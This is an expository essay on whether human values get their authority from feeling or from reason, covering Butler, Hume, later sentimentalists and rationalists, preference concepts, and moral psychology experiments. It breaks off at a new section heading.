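# Experience and Reason as Sources of the Authority of Human Values

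## What it means for a value to have authority

People's values are the things they care about and treat as worth pursuing or protecting, such as honesty, a friendship, good work or a quiet evening. Someone who values honesty thinks she ought to tell the truth even when a lie would suit her better. She treats honesty as having normative authority, which is the standing of a value, desire or judgement to settle what a person should do.

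Philosophers disagree about where the authority of values comes from. One tradition traces it to experience, meaning what people feel, enjoy, suffer and live through. Its main school is sentimentalism, which holds that values or value judgements depend on feelings and emotions. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume is the best-known sentimentalist. The other tradition traces it to reason, meaning what survives reflection or what anyone has reason to want. Some rationalists hold that reason fixes values and moral requirements, and others that it is how we know them. Immanuel Kant is the most influential rationalist.

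In an invented example, a woman called Mara watches short videos on 24 of 30 evenings and reads a novel on the other 6. She rates each evening during it, and the videos average 6.5 out of 10 and the novel 6.0. When she rates the evenings again the next morning, she rates the novel evenings higher. When she thinks about how she spends her time, she concludes that she should phone her sister, which she seldom does.

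### Power and authority

The videos plainly have some hold over Mara, but it is a separate question whether they have any claim on her. The classic statement of this difference is in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), by the Anglican preacher Joseph Butler. He imagines an opponent who thinks that everyone follows nature by acting on whatever impulse is strongest at the time. If that is right, the virtuous have no grounds for blaming the greedy or the dissolute, who follow their natures too.

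Butler replies with two cases. An animal follows its appetite into a baited snare and dies, and nothing in its nature stood against doing so. A man foresees the same ruin and rushes into it anyway for the sake of the pleasure. He too has followed his strongest desire, yet Butler thinks he has acted against his nature. The fact that he went against his cool concern for his own good isn't enough to explain this, since holding back would have gone against his appetite, which is also part of him. Butler concludes that concern for one's own good must differ from appetite in kind and not in strength, in that it has the right to govern whether or not it succeeds. He makes the same claim for conscience over every other motive, writing that "had it power, as it has manifest authority, it would absolutely govern the world."

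Butler also argues from the opposite assumption, that motives differ only in strength. A man who murders his father on his strongest impulse would then act as much in keeping with his nature as a dutiful son does, and a calm observer would have to approve of both equally. Butler takes this to be absurd. The example shows that people rank motives by something besides force. It is weaker as a proof that they are entitled to do so, because an opponent can answer that the observer's horror at the murder is one more strong feeling.

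It is also hard to explain why conscience in particular should be in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Joseph Butler’s Moral Philosophy* recounts an objection from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick that the rules of conscience are either reasonable in themselves, in which case conscience adds no authority of its own, or the orders of an arbitrary ruler. But a reader can accept that power and authority differ without accepting Butler's view that conscience is the motive with authority. Butler did not settle whether conscience belongs to reason or to feeling, and was willing to call it a "Sentiment of the Understanding" or a "Perception of the Heart".

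Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that pleasure and pain show people what they ought to do and also determine what they will do. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) quotes the passage in which he calls them "sovereign masters". These are two separate claims, and someone could accept either without the other.

### Causes and justifications

People also confuse what brings a value about with what justifies it. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, grants that this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, but objects that people's commitment to morality would not survive their believing it. They would see no reason to give up something they badly wanted just because a politician would like them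 docile. An account of morality's origins does not answer what she calls "the normative question", which is what justifies the claims that morality makes on people.

The origin of a belief doesn't always undermine it, though. A child may believe that seven eights are fifty-six only because a teacher drilled it in, and learning this later gives her no reason to doubt it. Suppose Mara thinks she should phone her sister because their mother always insisted on it. That explains why she thinks so, but it isn't enough to settle whether she should keep thinking it.

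Sentimentalists as well as rationalists have drawn this distinction. Francis Hutcheson, one of the first sentimentalists, separated "exciting" reasons, which move a person to act, from "justifying" reasons, and held that the moral sense supplies only the justifying kind.

A rule can tell people what to do without having authority in the full sense. Chess players have a reason to castle early, and visitors to Rome have a reason of etiquette to do as the Romans do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* contrasts these with the moral reason to be loyal to a friend, which seems to have a genuine claim on people's attention. The difference is hard to explain without circularity, and philosophers who treat reasons as the most basic normative facts still need to explain it.

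### What makes something valuable, and how anyone knows it

The primatologist Frans de Waal describes how J., a handyman in a small French seaside town, spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The work would normally have cost more than 600 euros. J. asked for nothing and was not even offered lunch, though the neighbour's wife cooked for her husband and ate with him. Some days later the neighbour told J. how much fun it would be to take a diving course together, which cost about 150 euros. J. said he would love to go but didn't have the money, and the neighbour went alone.

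Most people who hear this feel something against the neighbour and also think that he acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses the case to distinguish four questions about that thought: what explains why people have it, what it consists in, what makes it true if it is true, and how anyone could justify it. A philosopher may appeal to feelings in answering one of these questions but not another. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, likewise notes that thoroughgoing sentimentalists give feelings the main role in all four answers, but that one can give them that role in only one or two. Rationalism can be divided in a similar way. Kirkham, in *The Many Moral Rationalisms*, a review of a book of essays with that title, lists four theses that the book's editors treat as the core of rationalism: that reason is the source of moral judgements,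 that practical reason grounds moral requirements, that people can know those requirements a priori (without relying on observation), and that the requirements entail valid reasons for action.

The questions about truth and justification matter most for authority. The ground of a value is what makes the thing valuable; the evidence is whatever shows that it is. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever and no part of what makes the patient feverish. Experience and reason can each serve as ground or as evidence, which gives four combinations:

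- Experience is both ground and evidence. A burn is bad because of how it feels, and the person with the burn knows that it is bad by feeling it.
- Experience is the ground, and reason supplies the evidence. Kahneman and colleagues construct the total value of a long episode, such as a medical procedure, from how good or bad each moment of it feels. Only feelings go into the total, but nobody feels the total. It takes a calculation, and rules for doing it.
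- Reason is the ground, and experience supplies the evidence. Perhaps the neighbour acted wrongly because he broke a principle of fair return that anyone has reason to accept, and indignation is how people notice. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes a view that would fit this: sentiments detect properties outside the person, much as skin detects heat, and it takes further inquiry to find out what those properties are.
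- Reason is both. Samuel Clarke, a rationalist whom Butler knew and admired, held that actions fit or fail to fit the eternal nature of things, and that abstract arguments much like those of mathematics establish which do.

So a finding that people reach their moral verdicts through emotion would not, taken alone, show that emotion makes those verdicts true.

### Three senses of "experience" and three of "reason"

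"Experience" and "reason" each have several meanings. "Experience" can mean sensation, such as a toothache, the taste of honey, or the passing pleasantness that Mara tries to measure when she writes down 6.5. It can also mean emotion, which is usually about something and so, unlike a toothache, can be misplaced. Indignation on J.'s behalf would be misplaced if the neighbour had quietly paid J. in full. And it can mean having lived through something, such as poverty or bringing up a child. People who appeal to this kind of experience usually claim that it teaches. Sophie de Grouchy, a French philosopher who wrote on sympathy in 1798, thought that privileged people who skip the "school of pain and adversity" will lack compassion.

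In its narrowest sense, "reason" covers only consistency and the choice of means to ends. Hutcheson limited practical reason to this role. On his view, it can tell a person which action will best satisfy her preferences, given the odds, but not which ultimate ends to have. Even this kind of reason places some constraints on preferences. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. We can see that something has gone wrong without judging the merits of the stamps, though the example works only if she really will pay for every swap. Some rationalists rely heavily on coherence of this general kind. Michael Smith (2018), in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, treats the structural relations among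 a rational agent's desires and intentions as explanatorily fundamental.

"Reason" can also mean reflection on one's own desires. A person notices an urge and asks whether it really is a reason to act. If she then approves of the urge, philosophers call this reflective endorsement. Two people who reflect honestly on the same urge may reach different verdicts.

Clarke used "reason" in a more ambitious sense, to mean insight into reasons that hold for anyone, whatever they want. Kauppinen thinks that those who believe in a form of reasoning that motivates people and goes beyond means and ends have the burden of showing that it deserves to be called reasoning and that it delivers definite conclusions about ends. Many disputes over whether reason can choose people's goals arise because one side uses the thin sense of the word and the other uses Clarke's.

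### Desire, preference and value

A desire is a state of mind with several typical effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), when Nora wants tea, she tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and judges that tea seems like a good idea. Theories differ over which effect is essential. According to the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories define wanting as being disposed to take pleasure in the thing, or as the thing appearing good.

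In a well-known problem case for the action theory, a tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and his nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. If someone can be disposed to do something without wanting to, 24 evenings of videos may be weaker evidence of what Mara wants than they seem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's own ranking of one thing above another rather than a claim that it is better in some impersonal sense. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without reference to the mind. Most economists have not gone that far.

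"Value" is ambiguous. A person's values are what she cares about in a settled way and takes to give her reasons, while the value of a thing is how good it really is. A person's values can be mistaken, at least on any theory that allows for mistakes. Valuing also differs from desiring, since someone can desire a cigarette without valuing smoking.

Economists and philosophers have names for the different things that might count as a person's preferences. Kahneman and colleagues use the term "remembered utility" for ratings like the ones Mara gives in the morning.

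| Term | Meaning | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | A ranking inferred from a person's choices | Videos over the novel, 24 evenings to 6 |
| Stated preference | A ranking that a person reports when asked | Nobody has asked her |
| Experienced utility | How good or bad something feels while it is happening | Videos 6.5, novel 6.0 |
| Remembered utility | How good or bad an episode seems afterwards | Novel evenings higher |
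| Reflective preference | What a person actually prefers after thinking the matter over | Phoning her sister, if her "should" expresses a preference |
| Idealized preference | What a person would prefer under improved conditions, such as full information and no errors of reasoning | Unknown |

A person's choices can fail to reflect their interests even in simple cases. Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. For people with ordinary memories, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which are the person's actual interests. They argue that the two are more likely to differ when there is passive choice, complexity, limited personal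 experience, marketing by third parties, or a tradeoff between the present and the future. At least two of these could apply to Mara's evenings, if the next video starts unless she stops it and if the novel benefits her mostly the morning after. Some economists try to remove such influences and work out what a person would have chosen without making a mistake, which is known as preference purification. To do that for Mara, they would first have to decide which of her evenings were mistakes.

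More careful measurement would not settle which of the four facts about Mara shows what she values. She chose the videos far more often than the novel, but rated them only half a point higher in the moment. If the six novel evenings had been video evenings of the usual quality, her average for the whole period would have risen only from 6.4 to 6.5. Her morning ratings favour the novel. Her considered judgement favours a phone call, which has no rating, and is the only one of the four facts that is a thought about what she should do. Kahneman and colleagues, who want economists to measure how experiences feel, say that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has already made such feelings a relevant standard. Anyone who relied on Mara's choices, memories or reflections instead would first need a similar judgement.

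## Feeling as the ground of value

Hume is the usual starting point for the view that feelings ground values. The third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740, opens by attacking rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that people discover right and wrong much as they discover truths of geometry. Hume replied that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

### Hume's argument from motivation

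Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the first section of that book, argues from two premises:

1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reason alone never moves anyone to act.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume defends the first premise from ordinary life. People hold back from some acts because they think them unjust, and nobody would bother to teach moral rules that made no difference to conduct. Kauppinen takes this to be an observation about what people tend to do. Later philosophers usually make a stronger claim, that someone who says she ought to stop downloading films but feels no pull towards stopping doesn't really think it wrong. That is easy to doubt, since a man deep in depression may believe that he ought to answer his daughter's letters and feel no pull to do so. The weaker claim is safer, but it supports Hume's argument less, because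 judgement and action would also tend to go together if most people wanted to do what is right and used their judgements, however they reached them, to find out what that was.

Hume has two arguments for the second premise. The first is that reasoning establishes what is true or false, and only something that represents the world can be either. The belief that a bridge is open represents the bridge, and it is false if the bridge is closed. A passion, on Hume's view, represents nothing, so it cannot be false and no reasoning can contradict it. Second, Hume argues that reason can affect conduct in only two ways. It can reveal that something exists which a person is disposed to want or fear, or it can show him how to get what he wants. Suppose a man sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and then chooses a bad way of reaching it. Hume thinks these are the only mistakes that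 reasoning could reveal in what the man does, and that neither makes him wicked.

Modern followers of Hume distinguish beliefs from desires by what happens when they don't match the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car that won't start. Its owner stops believing that it works, but she still wants it to, so she calls a mechanic.

Rationalists answer that there are more kinds of reasoning than the two Hume lists. Kantians think that people also reason about what to do, and that this reasoning moves them. John McDowell, a contemporary philosopher influenced by Aristotle, compares two people who stay faithful to their partners. One struggles with temptation, while the other doesn't, because she sees her situation in a way that makes the temptation not count. McDowell holds that her seeing a reason explains what she does, without any separate desire. A Humean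 will object that a third person could see exactly what she sees and remain unmoved, but McDowell denies that this is possible.

That denial seems hard to test, since he can say of any unmoved person that she hasn't fully seen. Humeans can likewise suppose a desire whenever a belief seems to have moved someone, and often their only evidence for the desire is that the person acted. Examples alone are therefore unlikely to decide the second premise.

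The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. Suppose a walker infers from fresh tracks that a bear is close by, and runs. Hume would say, plausibly, that her fear moved her and the inference only gave her something to fear. But a moral judgement might work in the same way. A person could reach it by reasoning and then act on it because she is disposed to do what she judges right. Kauppinen points out that Hume has argued only that the process of reasoning does not motivate, whereas his first premise is about the state it produces, a moral judgement. Hume needs his maxim that "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive" to close the gap, but he never defends it. So the argument doesn't refute rationalism, though it does require rationalists to explain how a conclusion of reason influences what people do.

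### Where the vice in a murder lies

Apart from his argument about where moral judgements come from, Hume has an argument about what makes an act vicious, which bears more directly on the ground of value. He asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find passions, motives and thoughts, but won't find the vice until he looks within himself and finds disapproval there. Hume also thinks the vice is not a relation that reason could detect. If an oak drops a seed and the sapling grows until it overtops and kills the parent tree, the sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous son does to his father, yet nobody blames the sapling.

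A rationalist can say that the son, unlike the sapling, knows what he is doing. Hume answers that the will is only a different cause producing the same relations, which will persuade few people who don't already agree with him. The murder example is harder to answer. Someone might say that the vice lies in the victim's terror and lost years of life. Hume would reply that these are ordinary facts, and that saying they count against the act takes a further step. He complains in the same section that moralists move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

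The complaint also applies to Hume's own proposal. An observer's disapproval is another ordinary fact, and showing that it gives anyone a reason takes a further step. Hume seems to think this step is unnecessary. He writes that nothing concerns people more than their own pleasure and uneasiness, and that if these favour virtue, nothing more is required to regulate conduct. That may be enough for people whose feelings already favour virtue, but it offers no argument to anyone else.

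Taken literally, Hume's view is that someone who calls an act vicious means only that she has a feeling of blame when she thinks of it. He compares vice with colour and heat, which the science of his day located in the perceiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this literal reading. Suppose Ann says that eating people is wrong and Beth says that it isn't. If each is only describing her own feelings, both are right, they have nothing to disagree about, and Ann could be mistaken only about how she feels.

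### How Hume corrects feeling

Hume did not think that every feeling should count in moral judgment. He traces moral feeling to sympathy, the catching of another person's feelings. He compares people to strings tuned alike, so that the motion of one passes to the rest, and remarks that just the preparations for a surgical operation, with the bandages laid out and the irons heating, would fill him with pity and terror. But sympathy is stronger for friends than for strangers, and for countrymen than for foreigners. Yet Hume concedes in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that the English admire the same qualities in China as at home, so esteem cannot be sympathy alone, which would fade with distance.

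Hume's solution is that people judge character from "steady and general points of view". They set aside their own position and consider how someone affects those who deal with him. A diligent servant may stir more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a reader of Roman history. The master doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows that Brutus would stir more affection if he were equally close. Similarly, people don't think a beautiful face is less beautiful because they see it from twenty paces away. They also allow for bad luck, and still admire a generous man in a dungeon where he can help no one. Hume says they make these adjustments because they could hardly talk to one another about character if each spoke only from his own position.

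Hume accepts that reasoning is needed here, at least to establish how Brutus treated the people around him. He also accepts that people say "reason" demands impartiality, but he thinks they are describing a calm, general passion that rests on a distant view. On this account, one feeling corrects another, and reason informs those feelings.

Hume causes more trouble for his view when he concedes that some sentiments are too stubborn to correct, and that people then correct only their language. Someone who ranks Brutus above the servant in this way doesn't feel more for Brutus, but believes that she would in other circumstances. Kauppinen thinks that this is, on the whole, the better way to read Hume, with moral judgements as beliefs about how a trait would make people feel from the common point of view. Yet such a belief need not move anyone, and Hume himself observes that people's passions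 seldom follow these judgements all the way. The philosopher Richard Joyce suggests that a person could be as indifferent to the verdict of an ideal spectator as to the thought that drunken Vikings would mock her. So the more thoroughly Hume corrects feeling, the less he can rely on his main premise against reason, that moral judgements move people. A sentimentalist might answer that it is incoherent to believe that every impartial spectator would want you to help and yet have no wish to help. That may be right, but the answer relies on coherence, which is the rationalists' standard.

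Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) deals with the same problem in the arts. If a sentiment represents nothing outside itself, every sentiment about a poem is equally right, yet nobody takes seriously a reader who considers the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

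Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the kinsmen could taste what was there, but nothing found in the barrel could prove that the wine was good. Hume gets from a sharp palate to a verdict on quality by claiming that healthy human beings respond to the same things in much the same way. He gives up looking for a standard where they differ blamelessly. For example, a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and be right at each age.

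Hume says reason, if not part of taste, is at least "requisite" to it, because a critic must grasp how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. He is stricter about morals than about style. He can forgive an ancient poet for depicting princesses who fetch their own water, but says he cannot enjoy a poem that presents vicious conduct without blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* warns against reading the essay apart from the rest of his philosophy, and the general point of view in the *Treatise* is indeed an earlier version of the essay's unprejudiced critic.

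Reason can therefore inform our feelings, and Hume can still say consistently that it never supplies the liking or the blame. It is less clear why the corrected response should have more authority than the raw one. David Enoch, a contemporary realist about value, argues that it makes sense to prefer the better-placed observer only if there is something independent for her to observe correctly. We trust a working watch, for example, because there is a right time for it to show. Hume's defenders reply that people correct their feelings for a practical purpose, to avoid constant contradiction. This explains why people who live together need some common standard, but they would also stop contradicting each other if they all agreed to repeat the king's opinions. Hume therefore has to add that no other standpoint would suit them as well as sympathy with those whom a person's character affects.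 Korsgaard finds a different defence in Hume, which depends on whether moral feeling can approve of itself on reflection.

### Later sentimentalists

Jesse Prinz, a contemporary American philosopher, holds that moral judgements are emotions. Someone with a sentiment against stealing is disposed to be angry at thieves and to feel guilty if she steals. When she hears of a burglary and grows angry, her anger is her judgement that the burglar did wrong. Prinz thinks that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes and that they represent what they have the function of detecting, so her anger can be accurate or inaccurate. His theory easily explains why moral judgements motivate people, but it has more difficulty explaining how a tired official can judge a tax rule unjust without feeling any emotion.

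Prinz also holds that an action is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that almost every action has someone who condemns it and someone who approves of it, so female genital cutting would be both wrong and right. Prinz could say instead that it is wrong for one person and right for another, but then Ann and Beth would again not be contradicting each other.

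Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard try to restore the disagreement between Ann and Beth by arguing that Ann expresses an attitude rather than describing her feelings, much as someone who says that the sun is shining expresses a belief without mentioning the belief. On this view, Ann and Beth disagree in the way two people do when they cannot both get what they want. The view faces a long-running problem about logic, because attitudes are not true or false in the ordinary way, yet people draw valid conclusions from moral premises. Kauppinen judged in 2012 that no solution had won wide acceptance.

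McDowell and David Wiggins instead hold that a valuable thing merits a response, whether or not it gets one. A joke can be funny even if a tired audience doesn't laugh. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson explain what meriting an emotion involves. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague has won the promotion you wanted, your envy fits the facts, even if it is petty and will spoil the friendship. Its pettiness is a reason not to feel it, but doesn't show that the promotion wasn't worth having. Similarly, if a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire him, you have a reason to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable.

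This distinction is an advance because it lets a sentimentalist say that feelings can be wrong about their objects. Critics object that it explains value by "merit", which is itself a notion of value. McDowell accepts the circle and says that neither the value nor the response comes first. The answer to the question of authority depends largely on what determines merit. Adam Smith, a sentimentalist like Hume, thought that the sympathetic feelings of an impartial and well-informed spectator determine it. This keeps feeling as the ground of value, but the difficulty of explaining why the spectator should count remains. Christine Tappolet, who argues that emotions are perceptions of value, holds that admiration is correct when its object is admirable. If so, the value was already there and the feeling is evidence of it.

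### If people had felt differently

If feelings ground values, it seems that different feelings would have made different things valuable. A simple sentimentalist theory implies that if everyone came to approve of slavery, slavery would be right. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought it obvious that people would instead have become worse.

One reply defines "wrong" by the feelings that people actually have. Slavery would still be wrong in the imagined world because it would offend our current sentiments, including a strong desire not to live at another's mercy. Most people want this verdict, but the inhabitants of that world could define "wrong" by their own sentiments and say with equal confidence that we are mistaken. The reply specifies what we mean by "wrong" without showing that our feelings have any better claim than theirs.

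Blackburn has a similar answer that relies less on the meaning of a word. When someone says that slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, she is using the sentiments she actually has to condemn both slavery and the people who would approve of it, not describing from outside how morality works. She can consistently disapprove now of what a corrupted version of herself would like. A critic will object that this describes her confidence without justifying it. Blackburn would reply that the speaker has no other standpoint from which to judge.

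Others appeal to the ideal spectator, who would perhaps never approve of slavery, however popular it became. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for them, modelled on Plato's *Euthyphro*. If they describe the spectator as just and kind, they have assumed some values that do not depend on his responses. If they describe him only as informed, calm and impartial, he might approve of ethnic cleansing. Russ Shafer-Landau, who makes the second objection, admits he has no proof that every neutral description would lead to such results.

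The objection has more force for some values than for others. Peter Railton compares what is good for a person with sweetness. If human tongues had been different, different foods would have been sweet, and nobody would have been mistaken. That seems right about honey, and probably about most of what makes an evening enjoyable. Railton does not extend the comparison to cruelty, which he holds is wrong because it harms its victims, not because anyone disapproves of it. A sentimentalist who wants to treat cruelty like honey must either accept that cruelty need not have been wrong, as Sharon Street in effect does, or find some feature of moral feelings that tastes lack.

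### What experiments have found

Hume's claim that moral judgements come from feeling is partly a claim about psychology, and since about 2000 psychologists have tried to test it.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. All six had impaired bodily responses to disturbing pictures and a much reduced capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt, though their intellect was largely intact. The researchers compared them with 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed.

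The groups did not differ on the 18 scenarios without a moral issue, or on 11 "impersonal" moral ones, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed on 21 "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. In these, the odds that a frontal patient would say yes to the action were 2.8 times those for a healthy participant and 3.3 times those for a participant with damage elsewhere in the brain. The whole difference came from 13 scenarios on which people within the comparison groups disagreed, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. For these, the ratios were 4.7 and 5.4. In the other eight, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every frontal patient said no, as almost everyone else did.

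With six patients, the comparisons with healthy people only just reached the usual level of statistical significance, but the pattern is still informative. Independent raters found the eight easy scenarios as emotional as the 13 hard ones, yet the patients answered the easy ones normally. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, which is a problem for the view that each moral judgement requires a feeling at the time. It is less of a problem for a sentimentalist such as Shaun Nichols, who holds that people apply general rules without emotion but treat those rules as moral because emotions back them. The patients were all injured as adults, so they had had years of ordinary feeling in which to acquire their rules.

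Several later studies of frontal patients reached the same main result. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists two of them, along with work by Moretto and colleagues, who measured sweating as a sign of emotion. Healthy people who sweated less over the dilemmas endorsed harm more often, and frontal patients endorsed it without the usual bodily response. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more arousal than controls and refused more often to harm one person for the sake of others.

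Frontal patients do not necessarily make decisions by unemotional calculation. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, they reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger, which they distinguish from the patients' lack of concern for others. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that the game involved real money while the dilemmas asked only what ought to happen, and questions whether a simple loss of emotion can explain both results. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, the patients also tend to ignore intentions, judging attempted and accidental harms mostly by the outcome. *Human ventromedial prefrontal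 cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* tested real effort and found that 25 patients worked less hard to earn rewards for another person than 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people did.

*Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* describes patients who, unlike the six above, gave unusual answers even to the easy dilemmas. Patients who were worse at reading emotion in faces gave such answers more often. A 2026 review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reports that the study had 13 patients and 19 controls. A sentimentalist would expect these results if the disease eventually wears away the rules as well as the feelings, but dementia damages much more than emotion.

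Another weakness of this research is how it labels answers. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to sorting them into "utilitarian" or rational ones and "deontological" or emotional ones. The sorting works only if people reason in just these two ways, each way always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes a mistake. A participant who answers at random, or asks what a decent person would do, still gets one of the two labels. Their criticism weakens the claim that two systems compete in the brain, but not the simpler finding that damage to this region changes some moral answers.

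#### Disgust and psychopathy

If feelings drive moral judgement, changing how people feel should change their judgements. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word such as "often". Kauppinen reports that the participants rated entirely innocent actions as morally suspicious when the description contained the word. Other researchers used foul smells and bitter drinks to induce disgust.

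Later research has cast doubt on the effect. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made judgements harsher by an average of only 0.11 of a standard deviation. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01. Disgusting tastes and smells had seemed to have the strongest effect. But Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) report in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* that 11 laboratories, with 1,137 participants, found no reliable effect when they repeated an experiment with bitter drinks that Prinz had helped to run on 57 people.

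These failures are evidence against the idea that any passing feeling can change a moral judgment. They are weaker evidence against Hume, who thought that people correct for passing feelings. Sentimentalists have better evidence in the fact that people condemn the kinds of things that ordinarily make them angry or distressed, and experiments with bad smells have little bearing on that.

Psychopaths are a more direct test because they seem to reason normally but lack normal concern for others. Nichols relied on earlier work suggesting that they cannot tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventional ones, such as rules about dress. In the best-known study, by James Blair in 1995, imprisoned psychopaths treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and Blair suspected that they were trying to make a good impression. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral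 Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice test, so that nobody could look good by calling everything immoral. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, but some components of the score did, as did IQ.

This removes an often-cited piece of evidence for sentimentalism but doesn't show that sentimentalism is false. A prisoner can learn which acts other people regard as moral wrongs, just as a colour-blind man can learn that ripe tomatoes are red. A prisoner who sorts the acts correctly may not think them wrong himself.

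#### Whether argument changes anything

Haidt holds that people mostly reach moral verdicts by gut reaction and look for reasons afterwards. In his best-known example, people read about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with no harm to anyone. Most call it wrong and cite harms the story has ruled out. When the experimenter points this out, they still call it wrong but can't give a reason. Daniel Jacobson replies that they may have had a good reason they couldn't put into words, since sex between siblings carries obvious emotional risks even if this pair was lucky. Kauppinen adds that the result rules out only conscious reasoning.

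Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the effect of argument outside the laboratory in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

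*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), by the same three authors, repeated the study with 730 students but showed film of factory farms to only half of them. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who did not. Meat purchases fell again, from 30% to 23% of the total, possibly more among those who saw the film.

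Argument and discussion can evidently change both what people think and what they buy, which is more than Haidt's account would suggest. Hume could accept all of these figures. He would say that the students already cared about suffering and learned from the article where some of it was, and that providing such information is one of reason's two jobs.

### From the cause of a judgement to its authority

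The psychological findings about the frontal patients don't by themselves settle whether the patients' moral judgments are better or worse than other people's. Joshua Greene, whose brain-imaging work inspired much of this research, believes that the refusal to sacrifice one person for five comes from a gut reaction that philosophers such as Kant rationalize as principle. Someone who agrees may think that the patients see more clearly that five deaths are worse than one because they lack this reaction. Someone else may think that they have lost the ability to notice a real reason against smothering a child. Both accept the same odds ratios, which compare the patients' judgments with other people's rather than with what is right.

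More data help only when combined with a moral premise. The finding that frontal patients neglect intentions is evidence that they judge badly only if intentions matter to how wrong an act is. Similarly, to know whether the students who gave up meat after the class had learned something or had merely been talked into it, one has to know whether the argument was good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two sentimentalists could agree that emotions cause moral beliefs but disagree about whether emotions also justify them. If neither emotions nor anything else justifies these beliefs, people have no moral knowledge. Hutcheson saw the difficulty in 1728, when he imagined a critic asking how anyone could tell a healthy moral sense from a sickly one without first knowing by reason what is good. He answered that people correct their perception of colour by finding out when their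 eyes work well and looking again, not by reasoning. People broadly agree on which conditions are good for seeing colour. But to say which conditions are good for moral feeling, one must already have a view of what a sound judge would respond to, such as the intention behind an act or the suffering of an animal, and people with different feelings disagree about that.

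## Whether pleasure and pain show their own value

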